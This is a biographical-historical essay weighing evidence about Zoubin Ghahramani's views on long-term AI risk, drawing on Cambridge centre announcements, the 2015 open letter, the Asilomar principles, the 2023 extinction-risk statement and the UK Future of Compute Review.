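The University of Cambridge wrote in its December 2015 announcement that human-level machines, free of the constraints of biology, "might become much more intelligent than humans". Russell, who led the Berkeley site, suggested that this would be "the biggest event in human history". Hawking thought that it would probably do humanity either more good or more harm than anything before it, and so he saw "huge value in getting it right".

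Price was more restrained. He called machine intelligence one of the defining themes of the century and said that people had "barely begun to consider its ramifications, good or bad". He did not say which he thought more likely.

Ghahramani said that machines had reached "near-human abilities at many cognitive tasks", and gave image recognition, translation and driving as examples. He wanted to understand "where this is all leading" and to make sure that research in machine intelligence "continues to benefit humanity", which implies that he thought it was already doing good. He expected the centre to bring several disciplines together to guide the technology and study its implications. He did not mention extinction or machines more intelligent than people, and he gave no dates or probabilities.

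He took much the same line in his October 2016 interview with Cambridge's Department of Engineering. He said it was important to understand how technologies "can help rather than replace humans", and that the centre would study "both the concerns and the benefits to society". He was probably thinking of jobs and professional decisions, since the article was about uses such as medicine, finance and driverless cars. He also expected machines to "challenge our notions of intelligence" as they improved, which would make it more important for people to be able to trust what the machines told them. His worry about the future was that people would rely on answers they could not check, a much less extreme danger than losing control of civilisation.

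According to the same article, Hawking said at the centre's launch that month that AI could eradicate poverty and disease or hasten the end of civilisation as we know it. Ghahramani introduced the speech, which suggests he was willing to share a platform with someone who held this view, but not necessarily that he agreed with it.

The difference in tone is only weak evidence about what Ghahramani believed. His statement in the announcement was a few sentences long and appeared below quotations from Russell and Hawking that had already covered the most dramatic possibilities. The 2016 article was about whether people can trust machines that learn, so he talked about trust.

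### The 2015 open letter

Eleven months before the university announced the centre, many of the people behind it signed an open letter on the future of AI from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded. CRASSH reported that the letter followed a private conference, which Tallinn paid for and the institute ran with CSER. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter.

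The letter is on the Future of Life Institute's page for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They hoped AI might help to end disease and poverty, and wanted to avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The signatories credited "probabilistic and decision-theoretic representations and statistical learning methods" with bringing AI closer to neighbouring fields. Ghahramani had spent his career on such methods, and it is hard to see what he would have objected to in the letter.

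The prominent names on the institute's page include Price, Weller, Hawking, Russell, Bostrom and Shanahan, so the centre's future leaders at all four universities had signed. Ghahramani is not among those names.

Ghahramani's absence from the list is probably not significant, because it shows only that he was not an early signatory. AI Magazine, the journal of the field's main American society, printed the letter that winter with a very similar list of names. In an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the magazine explained that these were the earliest signatories, in the order in which they had signed. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, and the institute's total later passed 11,000. The first to sign were probably people who had attended the conference or knew the organisers. Ghahramani may have signed later.

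### The Asilomar AI Principles

There is better evidence for a second document. In early 2017, participants at another of the institute's conferences, at Asilomar in California, worked out 23 principles for developing AI. CSER's researchers and advisers were again involved, and in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, said he was delighted that they had helped to develop the principles.

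A reposted copy of the list of signatories to the principles includes Ghahramani and gives his title at CFI. A repost is weaker evidence than the Future of Life Institute's own list would be, but a false entry is unlikely. The institute describes several checks on the signatures to its 2015 letter, including confirmation by email and review by a staff member, and it presumably checked the signatures to the principles in a similar way.

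The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The last five principles concern the long term:

- **Capability caution:** because experts disagree, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- **Importance:** advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
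- **Risks:** people must plan for the risks of AI and try to reduce them, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with an effort in proportion to their expected impact.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** strict safety and control measures must apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly increase their quality or number.
- **Common good:** any superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

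Someone who signs the principle on capability caution can still think human-level AI very unlikely, but can't confidently call it impossible. Bayes' rule, which Ghahramani uses in his own work, gives a reason to accept this. Under the rule, a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so it is a mistake to give zero probability to anything that could happen. He is not known to have applied this argument to AI.

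The principle on risks depends on the phrase "expected impact", which usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose one signatory puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% and another at one in a million. If they count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the first expects 800 million deaths on average and the second 8,000. They would want very different amounts spent on prevention, but both could sign because the principle doesn't include a probability.

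In recursive self-improvement, an AI system would redesign itself to be more capable, and the new version would then be better at the next redesign. If each round were quicker than the last, people might not have time to test one version before the next appeared. The principle on self-improvement calls for strict controls on such systems but does not ban them, and the principle on the common good likewise allows people to build superintelligence.

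The institute has since taken much stronger positions. In March 2023 it called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Signing the 2017 principles does not imply support for either demand.

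Given who else signed, it is also hard to treat Ghahramani's signature as a sign of unusual concern. At one point the institute counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, and the total has since reached 5,720. They included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, Jeff Dean of Google and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Society, all leading figures in mainstream machine learning. LeCun is also one of the best-known sceptics about the danger of extinction from AI, so a researcher could sign the principles and still doubt that the danger was real.

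People also signed the list as a whole, and most of it is not about long-term risks. One principle says that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and another that any automated system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can check. Both are close to the centre's work on transparency. A researcher might have signed because of these principles and had little interest in superintelligence.

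Even supporters of the long-term principles interpreted them differently. In comments collected by the Future of Life Institute, Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of the organisation AI-Austin, said of the principle on importance that AI would bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'". She saw the principle as a reason to plan for technology that was already on its way.

Ghahramani's signature still goes further than anything he said about the centre in 2015 or 2016, because the principles explicitly mention existential risk. A researcher who dismissed the subject entirely would have had good reason not to sign. By signing, he at least accepted that people should plan for such risks in proportion to their likelihood and severity.

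### Why he might have joined

Ghahramani may have joined the centre because he accepted long-term risk as a serious subject. The centre had grown out of CSER, and when the university announced it, the university talked about machines far more intelligent than humans. A professor who regarded such machines as science fiction would probably not have wanted his name and photograph associated with the centre. His remark about needing to know where the field was leading also fits this explanation.

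His signature on the Asilomar principles fits it too, but is weak evidence of his motives for taking the post. He already held the post in December 2015, and the principles did not exist until 2017. His views could have changed in between, perhaps because he had spent a year working with Price and the others.

He may instead have joined for the centre's work on reliability and the social benefits of AI. That fits everything he is quoted as saying about the centre. It also fits his research, since he had spent years on systems that measure their own uncertainty, and the centre soon helped pay for a researcher in his group. He could have found this work attractive without having an opinion about superintelligence. There may also have been a more ordinary reason, such as a colleague asking him to help.

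These explanations are compatible, because some of the same tools would serve both purposes. A system that can detect when its answers are likely to be wrong is useful in a hospital today. It would be at least as useful if machines became so capable that their users could no longer check the answers, although it would not ensure that the machines had the right goals. The signatories of the 2015 letter also did not sharply separate the two kinds of work. They asked for systems that do what people want, which applies to a faulty driverless car as well as to a superintelligence.

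The explanations predict different choices only when money or time is short. For example, the centre might have had to choose between a researcher to study fairness in existing software and one to study the control of superhuman machines. Someone who had joined mainly because of long-term risk would be more likely to choose the second. Ghahramani's opinion on such a choice would be much better evidence of his priorities than his public statements are, but nobody has published a record of one.

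Most likely, he thought long-term risk was respectable enough to lend his name to a centre that studied it, but did not make it his own subject. This explains both his signature and the mildness of what he said, without assuming he had hidden views.

### The 2023 statement and the compute review

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

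Several founders of the two Cambridge centres signed the statement, including Price, Rees, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Russell signed it too, as did two people who had worked with Ghahramani: Hinton, in Toronto, and David Duvenaud, on the Automatic Statistician. Another signatory was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, where Ghahramani became a vice president, so his employer's leadership evidently did not regard the statement as off limits.

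Ghahramani's name is not among the hundreds in an October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, though that copy may be incomplete. If he did not sign, that would fit the view that he took the risk seriously without putting it first. The statement goes further than the Asilomar principles, which call for planning in proportion to the risk. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely can accept that, but would find it harder to rank AI with nuclear war, as the statement does.

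However, people decline to sign statements for many reasons, and some never see them. LeCun, Dean, Schölkopf and Weller are also missing from the copy, though Weller was among the first to sign the 2015 letter. Their absence does not mean that they all rejected the statement.

The second document came out of Ghahramani's work for the British government, leading a review of the country's advanced computing. The University of Cambridge announced the review in *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government* when he presented the results. "Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, and access to large amounts of it has driven much of the field's recent progress.

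Some researchers had wanted the review to deal with risk. In their submission, *Future of compute review*, they argued that AI systems trained with a lot of compute were particularly likely to have serious effects that were hard to predict. They asked the government to manage the risks in advance and suggested giving academics more compute, including for research on AI safety.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that the review lacked adequate strategies for making sure people used compute responsibly. In the version published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, they acknowledged that the review had recognised "novel risks" from such systems, but this recognition took up only a short paragraph in a long report.

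Whittlestone and colleagues thought this was a missed opportunity because compute is unusually easy to govern. The hardware is concentrated in a few places, easy to count and hard to copy, whereas algorithms and data can spread much more freely. A government that controls access to compute can supervise the riskiest projects and leave the rest of AI alone. Whittlestone and colleagues proposed different levels of access to publicly provided compute, and wanted companies to report training runs and perhaps eventually apply for licences.

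CSER published the response with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI. So the centre where CFI began was publicly calling for more attention to the dangers of advanced AI in a review led by CFI's first deputy director. Ghahramani had more influence over the review than over any open letter, and risk was a small part of it. This does not prove that he was indifferent to the dangers, because he led a panel rather than writing the review alone, and its main subject was how much computing capacity the country needed.
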